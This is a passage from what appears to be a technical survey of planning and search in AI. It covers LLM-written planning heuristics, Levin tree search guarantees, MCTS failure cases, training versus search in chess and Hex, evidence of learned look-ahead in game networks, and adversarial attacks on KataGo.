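Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a language model the rules of a planning domain, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and asked it 25 times for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. They kept the function that solved the most training tasks and tested it on larger ones. In the block-stacking domain, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488. Functions from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The best standard heuristic in Fast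 Downward, a highly optimised planner, solved 324, and the leading heuristic learned by statistical methods solved 371. R1's functions cost less than a dollar per domain to generate.

These functions still needed a search to make up for their mistakes. A heuristic can make a whole region of states look closer to the goal than it is, and the planner then has to work through that region before trying elsewhere. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) tried to avoid this problem with functions that let a planner reach the goal by repeatedly moving to a state with a better score. Whenever a function left the planner with no better state to move to, they showed the model where the function had failed and asked for a new version. This took three or four attempts per domain on average. Without any search, the resulting functions solved an average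 of 623 out of 900 test tasks. The 2025 method, rerun with the same newer model and a full search, solved 573, and a widely used standard heuristic called FF solved 298.

In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck only once, and its other failures were timeouts. In the previous section's terms, guidance had reduced the number of actions worth following at each step to exactly one. A planner that never backtracks spends its time preparing the task, scoring states and following the path, so some of the computation saved by searching fewer states may now go into scoring each one.

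Guaranteeing the shortest plan remains much harder. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote admissible heuristics for A* and proofs of their admissibility, which a computer checked. One heuristic, for a passenger lift, counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board and one for each other floor the lift still has to visit. No plan can use fewer actions than this total. The heuristics took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain to produce. A* with these heuristics solved 281 of the same 900 tasks under the same five-minute limit, while the leading optimal planner, Scorpion, solved 221. On the 595 tasks with more objects than any training task, it solved 53, less than 10%, and Scorpion solved 13.

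Each of these heuristics is specific to one domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristics that must work in any domain. The best one solved 368 of 720 tasks, while the best of 19 hand-made heuristics solved 352. Most of the advantage in the other experiments therefore seems to come from knowledge of the particular domain.

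Some domains also have less structure for a value function to exploit. In block stacking, the search-free functions solved 77 of 90 tasks on average, while FF solved 23. In Sokoban, they solved 30 and FF solved 29. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. It is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a simple strategy for it. Pereira and colleagues point out that finding a heuristic that leads straight to the goal of a given task is as hard as solving the task. Their method is useful when one short program can serve a whole family of tasks, because the program has to be found only once.

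## Learned policies: searching only the likely moves

While a value function limits how deep a search has to go, a policy limits how widely it spreads by letting the program try the likely actions first. In chess, a good policy gives nearly all the probability to the few moves a strong player would seriously consider. For one search algorithm, a theorem relates the quality of the policy directly to the amount of search.

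### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search for single-agent problems where the effects of actions are known, such as sliding puzzles. The algorithm looks for any solution, not necessarily the shortest.

The policy gives each path a probability, π, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The program gives a path of d steps a score of d/π. It repeatedly takes the path with the lowest score that it hasn't yet extended, checks whether that path ends at the goal, and if not, adds every path that extends it by one step. Suppose there are two actions at each step and the policy always gives one of them a probability of 0.9. The program follows the more likely action for five steps, reaching a score of 5/0.9^5, or about 8.5. A sixth step would raise the score to 11.3, so the program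 first goes back and tries the other opening action, which has a score of 1/0.1 = 10.

Ranking paths by probability alone can fail. If one of two equally likely doors opens onto an endless corridor with no further choices, every path along it has π = 1/2, so the program could follow it forever and never reach a solution with π = 1/4 behind the other door. Ranking by d/π avoids this because the ratio rises with every step along the corridor, so the program eventually tries the other door.

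If a solution is d steps deep and has probability π, Levin tree search expands at most 1 + d/π nodes before reaching it. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) gives a short proof. Let c be the solution's cost, d/π. Costs only rise along a path, so every path the program has explored by then costs at most c, which means its length is at most c times its probability. The explored paths from the start to the tips of the search tree are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their lengths to at most c. Every explored node except the start lies on one of these paths, so there are at most 1 + c nodes.

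No other way of using the policy can do much better in general. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) proves that for any policy and any search algorithm, some problems require almost d/π expansions.

### How accurate the policy has to be

If a policy gives the right action the same probability, p, at every step of a solution, the bound is about d/p^d. The table shows how the bound changes with the length of the solution.

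| Probability of the right action | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,240 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 10^304 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 3.8 million | 6 × 10^48 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 273 | 23 million |
| 0.999 | 10 | 111 | 2,720 |

The amount of search still grows exponentially with depth, but the base is 1/p instead of the branching factor. At p = 0.9 the base is about 1.11, however many actions are available. This makes finding a 100-step solution feasible, but finding a 1,000-step solution would still take far too much search.

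For the search effort to stay manageable as solutions get longer, the chance of a wrong move at each step has to fall roughly as 1/d, so a solution ten times longer requires a chance of error ten times smaller. If that chance is exactly 1/d, the policy gives the whole solution a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, and the bound is about 2.7 expansions per step. In the table, this corresponds to a probability of choosing the right move of 0.9 for 10 steps, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000.

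Real policies are more confident at some steps than at others. If a policy gives the right action a probability of 0.99 at 99 steps but only 0.001 at the remaining one, the bound rises from 273 to about 270,000. A search of that size is still feasible, but three such unlikely moves would raise the bound to about 3 × 10^11. The search would never find a move to which the policy gives zero probability.

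The bound also considers only one solution at a time, which can make a problem look harder than it is. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree in which half of all paths of length d are solutions, but each has a probability of only 2^−d. Levin tree search needs at least 2^d expansions because it works through short paths systematically, while sampling whole paths from the policy succeeds on every second attempt, on average. When a task has many acceptable plans, repeated sampling can take much less computation than systematic search, because its chance of success depends on the total probability of all those plans.

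### Results on Sokoban and other puzzles

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. It solved 88 levels when its policy gave every move the same probability and the search was limited to 100,000 expansions per level. With a trained neural network as its policy, it solved all 1,000 using 6.6 million expansions in total. LAMA, a leading planner that relies on a heuristic, also solved them all, using 3.2 million.

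Two levels account for the difference. On the other 998, Levin tree search used 2.7 million expansions and LAMA used 3.1 million. During training, the network attempted each level with a single sequence of moves and solved only the easiest 65%, so it had learned little about the hardest ones. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy reduced the total to 5 million, because it kept the policy from giving a necessary move almost no probability. But the mixing also multiplies the bound by about e^(0.01d), which grows exponentially with the solution length d. The factor is 1.5 for a 40-step solution and 22,000 for a 1,000-step solution.

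Training took 3.5 billion steps, far more than all the searches combined. An exhaustive search of a single level would need about that many expansions to reach depth 16, and most solutions are over 30 moves deep.

Policy-guided heuristic search, which Orseau and Lelis introduced in 2021, adds an estimate, h, of the number of steps remaining. Its simplest form ranks paths by (d + h)/π, lowest first. A more aggressive version, PHS*, also predicts how much more probability a path will lose before reaching the goal, assuming the average rate of loss stays the same. Suppose a path has taken ten steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and has an estimated 20 left. Levin tree search scores it at 10/0.9^10, or about 29, while PHS* scores it at 30/0.9^30, or about 708. PHS* can therefore distinguish a promising start from a nearly finished path.

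Orseau and Lelis compared several methods that had to learn from scratch by solving training problems. The table gives their results on 1,000 test problems of each kind, with expansions averaged over the problems each method solved. Weighted A* multiplies A*'s heuristic by 1.5 to search faster, but no longer guarantees a shortest plan.

| Method | Learned guide | Sokoban: solved | Sokoban: expansions | 5×5 sliding puzzle: solved | 5×5 sliding puzzle: expansions |
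|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | value | 995 | 8,697 | 3 | 34,146 |
| Weighted A* | value | 1,000 | 3,729 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| Levin tree search | policy | 1,000 | 2,640 | 9 | 39,006 |
| PHS* | both | 1,000 | 1,522 | 1,000 | 2,867 |
| AlphaZero-style MCTS | both | 229 | 10,021 | 0 | – |

Levin tree search failed on the sliding puzzles because it had learned a poor policy. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simpler model that combines predictions from small patterns on the board. Levin tree search then solved every test puzzle, with an average of 5,667 expansions. It also solved every test Rubik's Cube, averaging 498 expansions and 82 turns per solution. An earlier program, DeepCubeA, used about 600,000 expansions per cube to find solutions averaging 21.5 turns. Levin tree search found longer solutions with about a thousandth of the expansions, though DeepCubeA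 was designed to find short ones.

Each step has 12 possible turns, so b^d for an 82-turn solution is about 10^88. If the d/π bound were exact, 498 expansions would correspond to a policy that gives the right turn a probability of about 98% at each step.

The best guide for a search still depends on the problem. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, report that weighted A* averaged 1,201 expansions on Sokoban, while Levin tree search averaged 1,914. In a route-planning puzzle where visiting a city twice makes the goal unreachable, weighted A* needed 180,381 expansions and Levin tree search needed 217. In BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds and keys, Levin tree search solved 10 of 100 test problems, although versions that restart the search from intermediate states solved all 100. These programs learn from the solutions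 they find, so a poor policy can stay poor because the search solves few training problems and gives it little to learn from.

### How Monte Carlo tree search uses a policy

Levin tree search assumes that there is no opponent and that nothing happens by chance. Game programs more often use MCTS, which dates from 2006. It was a breakthrough in Go, where, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a position offers around 200 moves. Go programmers also lacked a good way to evaluate positions. MCTS repeats four phases until its budget runs out:

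1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing one move at each level, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates the new position's value. Early Go programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.
4. *Backup.* It updates the visit count and average result of every position along the path it followed.

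The program then plays the move with the best average or, in some versions, the most visits.

The selection rule determines where the tree grows. In UCT, the most common version, a move's score is its average result plus an exploration bonus, c√(ln N / n). N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c is a constant. The bonus shrinks when the program tries the move and slowly grows when it tries others, so the program eventually retries every move.

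AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, added two neural networks, which Google DeepMind describes as a policy network that selects the next move and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaZero learns both policy and value from games against itself. It uses the value instead of random play to evaluate positions, and the policy in the selection bonus, which becomes cP√N / (1 + n), where P is the policy's probability for the move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 2. A move with P = 0.6 that the program has tried 59 times gets a bonus of 0.2. An untried move with P = 0.02 gets 0.4, so the program will try it if its estimated value is no more than 0.2 below the first move's. An untried move with P = 0.001 gets only 0.02, so the program probably won't try it until much later.

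This works well in games but much less well in puzzles that give no reward until they are solved. Orseau and colleagues note that without intermediate rewards, MCTS searches uniformly. It also returns to the top of the tree before every expansion, which wastes time when actions have predictable effects. These weaknesses help explain its poor results in the table above.

### When early rewards mislead

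MCTS can also do far worse than exhaustive search. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a problem in which the program can stop or continue at each of D steps. Continuing to the end earns the highest reward, 1. With D = 20, stopping at the first step earns 0.95, stopping at the second earns 0.90, and the reward keeps falling until just before the end.

Until the program has reached the end once, continuing always has a lower average than stopping immediately. Only the exploration bonus can make the program continue, and the bonus must do so at every step of a single trial for the program to reach the end. Under AlphaZero's rule, the bonus grows with the square root of the number of visits to a position, so each position needs roughly the square of the number of visits the next one needs. Over D steps, this repeated squaring makes the number of trials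 doubly exponential in D, of the form 2^(2^D). UCT's bonus grows even more slowly, so the number of trials it needs is a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, fixed an oversight in the 2007 proofs and extended them to AlphaZero's rule. With D = 20 and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 trials, or about 10^77. (They print a figure above 10^200, apparently because they used natural logarithms instead of base 2.) A complete binary tree of depth 20 has only about two million nodes. If Levin tree search treated the top reward as its goal, it would ignore the smaller rewards and so need at most 21 million expansions, even with a policy that gave both actions equal probability.

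These results assume that the policy gives both actions equal probability and that the program keeps revisiting finished branches. A better policy would favour continuing, and a program that marked finished branches could avoid the problem as stated. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a version of UCT with a much larger exploration bonus, whose worst case is only singly exponential. But it samples good and bad branches almost equally for a long time, even when the difference is obvious, so it loses much of what makes MCTS useful.

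In most games, a good move tends to lead to positions that look good, so the averages roughly favour the better moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2017 study that found random play informative when rewards vary smoothly across neighbouring positions. In the 2007 problem, by contrast, every reward before the last one is evidence against the right action.

Milder traps are common in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, examined 50 grandmaster games and found that 52% contained a position where searches two and eight half-moves deep gave significantly different values for the best move. They gave UCT a standard chess evaluation function and 50,000 iterations per move, and it played only about as well as an exhaustive search two half-moves deep. In artificial games, the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of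 the critical choices. AlphaZero later played excellent chess using MCTS with learned guidance, but programs of this type can still fail on positions like Plaskett's Puzzle, where the key move looks like a blunder.

### Searching over a language model's thoughts

A language model already provides a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses these probabilities to run Levin tree search over "thoughts", short pieces of text that each express one step of a solution. In a block-stacking problem, a thought might be an instruction to pick up a particular block. A thought's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments the model generates one at a time.

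Other methods often use a separate model query to evaluate each thought. Levin tree search doesn't need this extra query, so each thought counted once towards its budget and twice towards the budgets of methods that use the extra query. The program sampled up to three thoughts at each expansion and removed duplicates, which limits the total to about 3d/π thoughts. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, accuracy on two-step block-stacking problems stopped improving at a budget of 15 thoughts.

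The main comparison was with a guided depth-first search, which follows the most promising thought and backtracks only when it gets stuck. The researchers set the budget high enough for the depth-first search to reach an answer on every problem. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest of the four models overall:

| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
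| Block stacking, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Block stacking, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Block stacking, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Logical deduction | 70.4% | 49.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well as the depth-first search on every task with all four models, but both searches did poorly on longer plans. With the 3B model, neither solved any block-stacking problem of ten or twelve steps. These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about the search methods than about what language models can plan.

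Accuracy also depended on how heavily the search weighted the model's probabilities. In one test on four-step problems, Pendurkar and Sharon exaggerated the differences between probabilities, so the search concentrated on the likeliest thoughts. Accuracy was 4.5% after five seconds and levelled off at about 8.5%. With settings closer to the model's own probabilities, accuracy started below 4% but reached 10.5–12% after 20 seconds. When they flattened the probabilities so much that the search spread out almost evenly, accuracy reached only about 2%.

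The theorem gives a weaker guarantee here than it does for puzzles. If the program never samples a necessary thought, further search cannot recover it. A puzzle program can also check whether it has reached the goal, but this one stops as soon as the model's output indicates that it has finished, even if the answer is wrong. The bound therefore limits how long the search takes to reach any answer, not necessarily a correct one.

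## Training in place of search: evidence from board games

A game program can search during training and use the results to improve its policy and value function, so that it later needs less search per move to play equally well. This is *amortized search*, in which the program does much of its searching in advance and every later move benefits. Board games are useful for studying this because researchers can separately vary the computation used for training and for each move, then have the resulting programs play each other.

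### How a network learns from its own search

Researchers call the basic method *expert iteration*. The "expert" is a neural network combined with search, and its apprentice is the same network without search. AlphaZero's version repeats four steps:

1. The network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Guided by these estimates, MCTS examines several hundred positions, and the program chooses a move that received many visits.
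3. The program adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards each move's share of the visits, and its value estimates move towards the result of the game.
4. The program plays new games with the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the sacrifice turns out well in the search and receives 360 of the 600 visits. The training target for that move is then 60%. After many similar examples, the network might give such sacrifices 30% before any search. The next search will reach their consequences sooner and can use the remaining visits to look further ahead. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes how this process takes a network from random play to superhuman play without any human examples.

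Most of the computation in training goes into producing the games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues note in *Chessformer* (2026) that each position in a training game typically requires hundreds of network evaluations. In Neumann and Gros's experiments in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), the program evaluated positions about 2,000 times for each adjustment to the network.

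*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network trained on 500 million games from an earlier run of Leela Chess Zero. Each game has about 200 positions, and Leela examined about 600 nodes per move, so generating the games took roughly 6 × 10^13 network evaluations. The trained network needs only one evaluation to choose a move. Even if it played as well as the 600-node search, it would have to make about 100 billion moves to save as many evaluations as the games required. However, other networks can learn from the same games, and their savings would count toward that total.

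### ChessBench: imitating Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network can replace search. They took ten million human games from the chess site Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years. The resulting dataset is called ChessBench.

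The team then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without building a search tree.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (fast chess) on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training set.

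The description "without search" needs two small qualifications. Monroe and Chalmers point out that scoring every legal move amounts to a search one step deep. Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five appeared to have a winning chance above 99%. Their training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five, and sometimes switched between winning plans without completing either.

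The rating of 2895 also depends on the opponents. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested them against people in slower games with classical time limits.

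Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. The tournament ratings are comparable with each other, but not with the 2895 rating from games against humans.

| Program | Policy's first choice | Best value one move ahead | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
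| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2935 |

Leela gained 440 Elo points when it used 400 simulations instead of its value network alone, so the version with search would be expected to score about 93% against the version without. The ChessBench network trained on billions of examples but still finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that generated its training data. Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. The network with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, compared with 2259 for 136 million and 2299 for 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap with Stockfish.

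The table also shows that search still helps after training. Going from one network evaluation to about 400 raised Leela's rating by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693. That is 218 and 266 points for each tenfold increase in evaluations, close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found across six decades of chess programs. Training gave these programs a much better starting point, but improving further through search still required exponentially more computation.

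### Searchless chess since ChessBench

Later networks have played better with far less computation. Monroe and Chalmers matched the ChessBench network with a thirtieth of the computation per move. In 2026, Monroe and colleagues reached a rating of 2374 with a single network evaluation, which takes about one fifty-sixth of the computation that the ChessBench network needs to score all the legal moves. Scoring every move with their network's value function raised the rating to 2466. Much of the improvement came from a design that suits chess by treating each square as a separate input and adapting to the ways pieces move.

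The network learned from Leela's searches, and the quality of those searches seems to have mattered more than the network that guided them. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues got almost identical results whether the games came from an older or a newer type of network.

The new network also improved play with search, adding over 100 rating points to the full Leela engine, which went on to win several computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Both leading engines still rely on search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a standard computer rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026.

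*CHSM8* (2026) directly compares better training with more search. The chess model ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own three-step search, which increased its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. One CHSM8 model, using a single network evaluation per move, played about evenly with this slower version. Better training therefore provided roughly the same benefit as a search that made ChessLFM take about thirty times as long per move.

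Miłosz and colleagues tested how far one of the strongest of these networks, a released Leela network, can look ahead in positions where one side can force checkmate. At every turn, the network had to choose a move that preserved the mate, using only one evaluation. The last column gives the size of an exhaustive search to the same depth, assuming 35 legal moves in each position.

| Forced mate in | Depth in half-moves | Solved without search | Positions at that depth |
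|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 99.9% | 35 |
| 2 moves | 3 | 98.8% | 43,000 |
| 3 moves | 5 | 92.6% | 53 million |
| 4 moves | 7 | 77.2% | 64 billion |
| 5 moves | 9 | 58.0% | 79 trillion |

The network often finds mates that would take an enormous exhaustive search, but it becomes less reliable as they get longer. This is partly because longer mates require more correct moves, and partly because the first move gets harder to find. The network solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four. After the first move of a mate in five, the player has a mate in four. If that position is about as hard as a typical mate in four, the network finds the first move about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three.

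Yet the network missed over 1% of mates in two, which are short enough for an exhaustive search to solve in a fraction of a second. Learned judgment can therefore replace a long search in most positions and still fail in some simple ones.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the network by having it play itself without search. Accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but the best version gained only about 17 rating points. They also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved more puzzles than any other version, 96.8% on a broad test set, but its rating fell by 258 points. Most positions in a game contain no winning combination, so getting better at finding combinations can make a network worse at choosing ordinary good moves.

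### Trading training for search in Hex

Chess shows that training can replace some search, but not how much training is needed to replace a given amount of search. Jones measured this tradeoff in Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could use it as a fixed standard of play.

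Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Saving copies during training produced 2,800 versions. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version on the same board size, about 700 million games in all. The best versions played about as well as MoHex.

On the 9×9 board, Jones then let the saved versions search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes per move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the inference-time compute. By this rule, a program that needs a 512-node search could do without the search if it had about 200 times as much training compute. Further training can't reduce the inference-time compute below that point, because choosing a move takes at least one evaluation.

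Whether extra training saves compute overall depends on how often someone uses the program. If the original training took as much compute as a million searches, ten times as much training would take nine million searches' worth more. It would save fourteen fifteenths of a search per move, so the savings would make up for the extra training after about ten million moves. For a single hard problem that won't recur, searching usually takes less compute. Jones gives a related reason why training and search differ. A search only has to find a good answer for the current position, while training has to improve the answers for all the positions the program might meet.

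Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by about 118,000. To play better than random, a program needed about four times as much training with each increase in size.

A fully trained Hex program can choose a move with very little search on any of these boards, but the compute needed to train it grows exponentially with the board's width. Jones's program needed a little under three hours of training on one graphics processor to reach perfect play at 9×9. If training time kept growing sevenfold with each one-cell increase in width, an 11×11 board would take about six days on the same processor, and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years.

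However, this exponential growth is much slower than that of exhaustive search. Two players can fill a 3×3 board in 362,880 orders, and a 9×9 board in about 6 × 10^120. From the smaller board to the larger, training compute rose by a factor of 118,000, while the number of orders rose by a factor of about 10^115. The longest possible game went from 9 moves to 81, so training compute grew much more slowly than any fixed branching factor raised to the number of moves.

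Perfect play is also a very demanding target. The best Go programs beat every human on a 19×19 board without playing perfectly. In Hex, below perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, and a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of their games.

Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into columns and have at most seven moves per turn. In Pentago, they place a token and then rotate a quarter of the board, which allows up to 288 moves. In both games, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied a program's odds of winning by about 3.5, equivalent to 220 rating points.

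That similarity would be surprising if planning meant exhaustive search. With tenfold more computation, an exhaustive search gains nearly three times as many steps in Connect Four as in Pentago, because ln 288 is about 2.9 times ln 7. The results suggest that the difficulty of learning good judgment can depend on something other than the number of possible moves. However, two games are not enough to establish that the branching factor never matters, and a similar rate of improvement doesn't mean that both games take the same amount of computation to master.

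### Do the networks look ahead internally?

A network that picks good moves after one evaluation might rely entirely on patterns, such as recognising that a knight attacking two pieces tends to win one of them. Or it might have learned to work through future moves internally, so that training replaced an explicit search with a hidden one. Researchers have looked for such a search in Leela's policy network and in programs that play Sokoban.

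In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. They changed a detail of each position, ran the network on the changed position, and copied small parts of its internal calculation over the same parts of a run on the original position. If replacing a part spoils the answer, the original part must have held information the network needed.

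The most revealing effects came from the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. Copying the information on that square typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13% would. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple decoder to read the player's next move from the network's internal state. It identified the move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar decoder on an untrained network.

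They did not find out exactly how the network does this, and they studied only one line of play in unusually complicated positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and found traces of moves up to seven half-moves into the sequence, although the signal was weak by then. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, since damaging the information about one line often made the network choose the other.

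Seven half-moves is also the length of a forced mate in four, where the accuracy measured by Miłosz and colleagues had fallen to 77%. The two studies used different versions of Leela, so this may be a coincidence. But a network of this kind performs a fixed number of calculations for every position, spread over 15 successive layers in the version Jenner and Cruz studied. It can't carry out a search that grows with b^d, so any internal look-ahead has to be extremely selective.

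Adding layers doesn't remove the limit, at least at the scales researchers have tried. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

Even when the network finds the right move internally, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the solution after a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to safety, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

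A very small search would also have recovered most of them. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value function gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so comparing those two positions would have been enough. A program can therefore benefit from search even when its network already contains the information needed to choose the correct move.

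*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure. White could checkmate immediately, but Leela's network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to calculations that gave too much weight to defending a pawn.

Evidence of internal planning is more complete in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its actions would do. The researchers could read from its internal state which way it would later push each box, and could change its behaviour by writing a different plan there. The network built routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time,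 and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. The network stores its plan as a map of directions and extends each route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. Erasing the stored directions reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing its other stored information reduced it by 10.5%.

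Such a network also does better with extra time. Letting it process the first image of a level ten times before moving raises its success rate by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, as expected if the network had learned to solve the medium levels without the extra time.

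The levels a network trains on still limit how long its plans can be. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10×10 boards. They got it to solve a 40×40 level by making the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes from fading. The procedure the network had learned could work at greater distances, but the researchers had to adjust the network before it did.

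### When a position is unlike the training games

Training can do the work of search in advance only if later positions resemble the ones the network learned from. Chess960 tests this by using the same pieces as chess but starting the back row in one of 960 arrangements. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network drops closer to amateur level in this game. The rules of movement and the branching factor are almost unchanged, so a program that relied only on exhaustive search would lose very little strength.

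KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned largely through self-play, as AlphaZero did, plays far better than any human under normal conditions. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

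The attacker's main method was to encourage KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo kept rating the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. A strong human player learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Such rings rarely occur in self-play, so KataGo had had little practice judging them.

KataGo was searching in these games, but neither the policy nor the value function guiding its search indicated that the ring was in danger. Larger searches made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. An exhaustive search would have found the capture only once it was a few moves away, because exhaustive search can't look further ahead than that on a Go board.

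More training on the weakness has only partly helped. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024), tested programs trained against the attack and one with a different type of network. These defences worked against some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every program tested.

Most planning doesn't involve an opponent who looks for such errors, so a planner may rarely encounter the worst of them. But any planner that compares many plans tends to select ones that its value function overrates. The risk is greatest for plans unlike anything in its training, where the value function is least reliable and the planner would most need to search.

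## Subgoals and hierarchical planning

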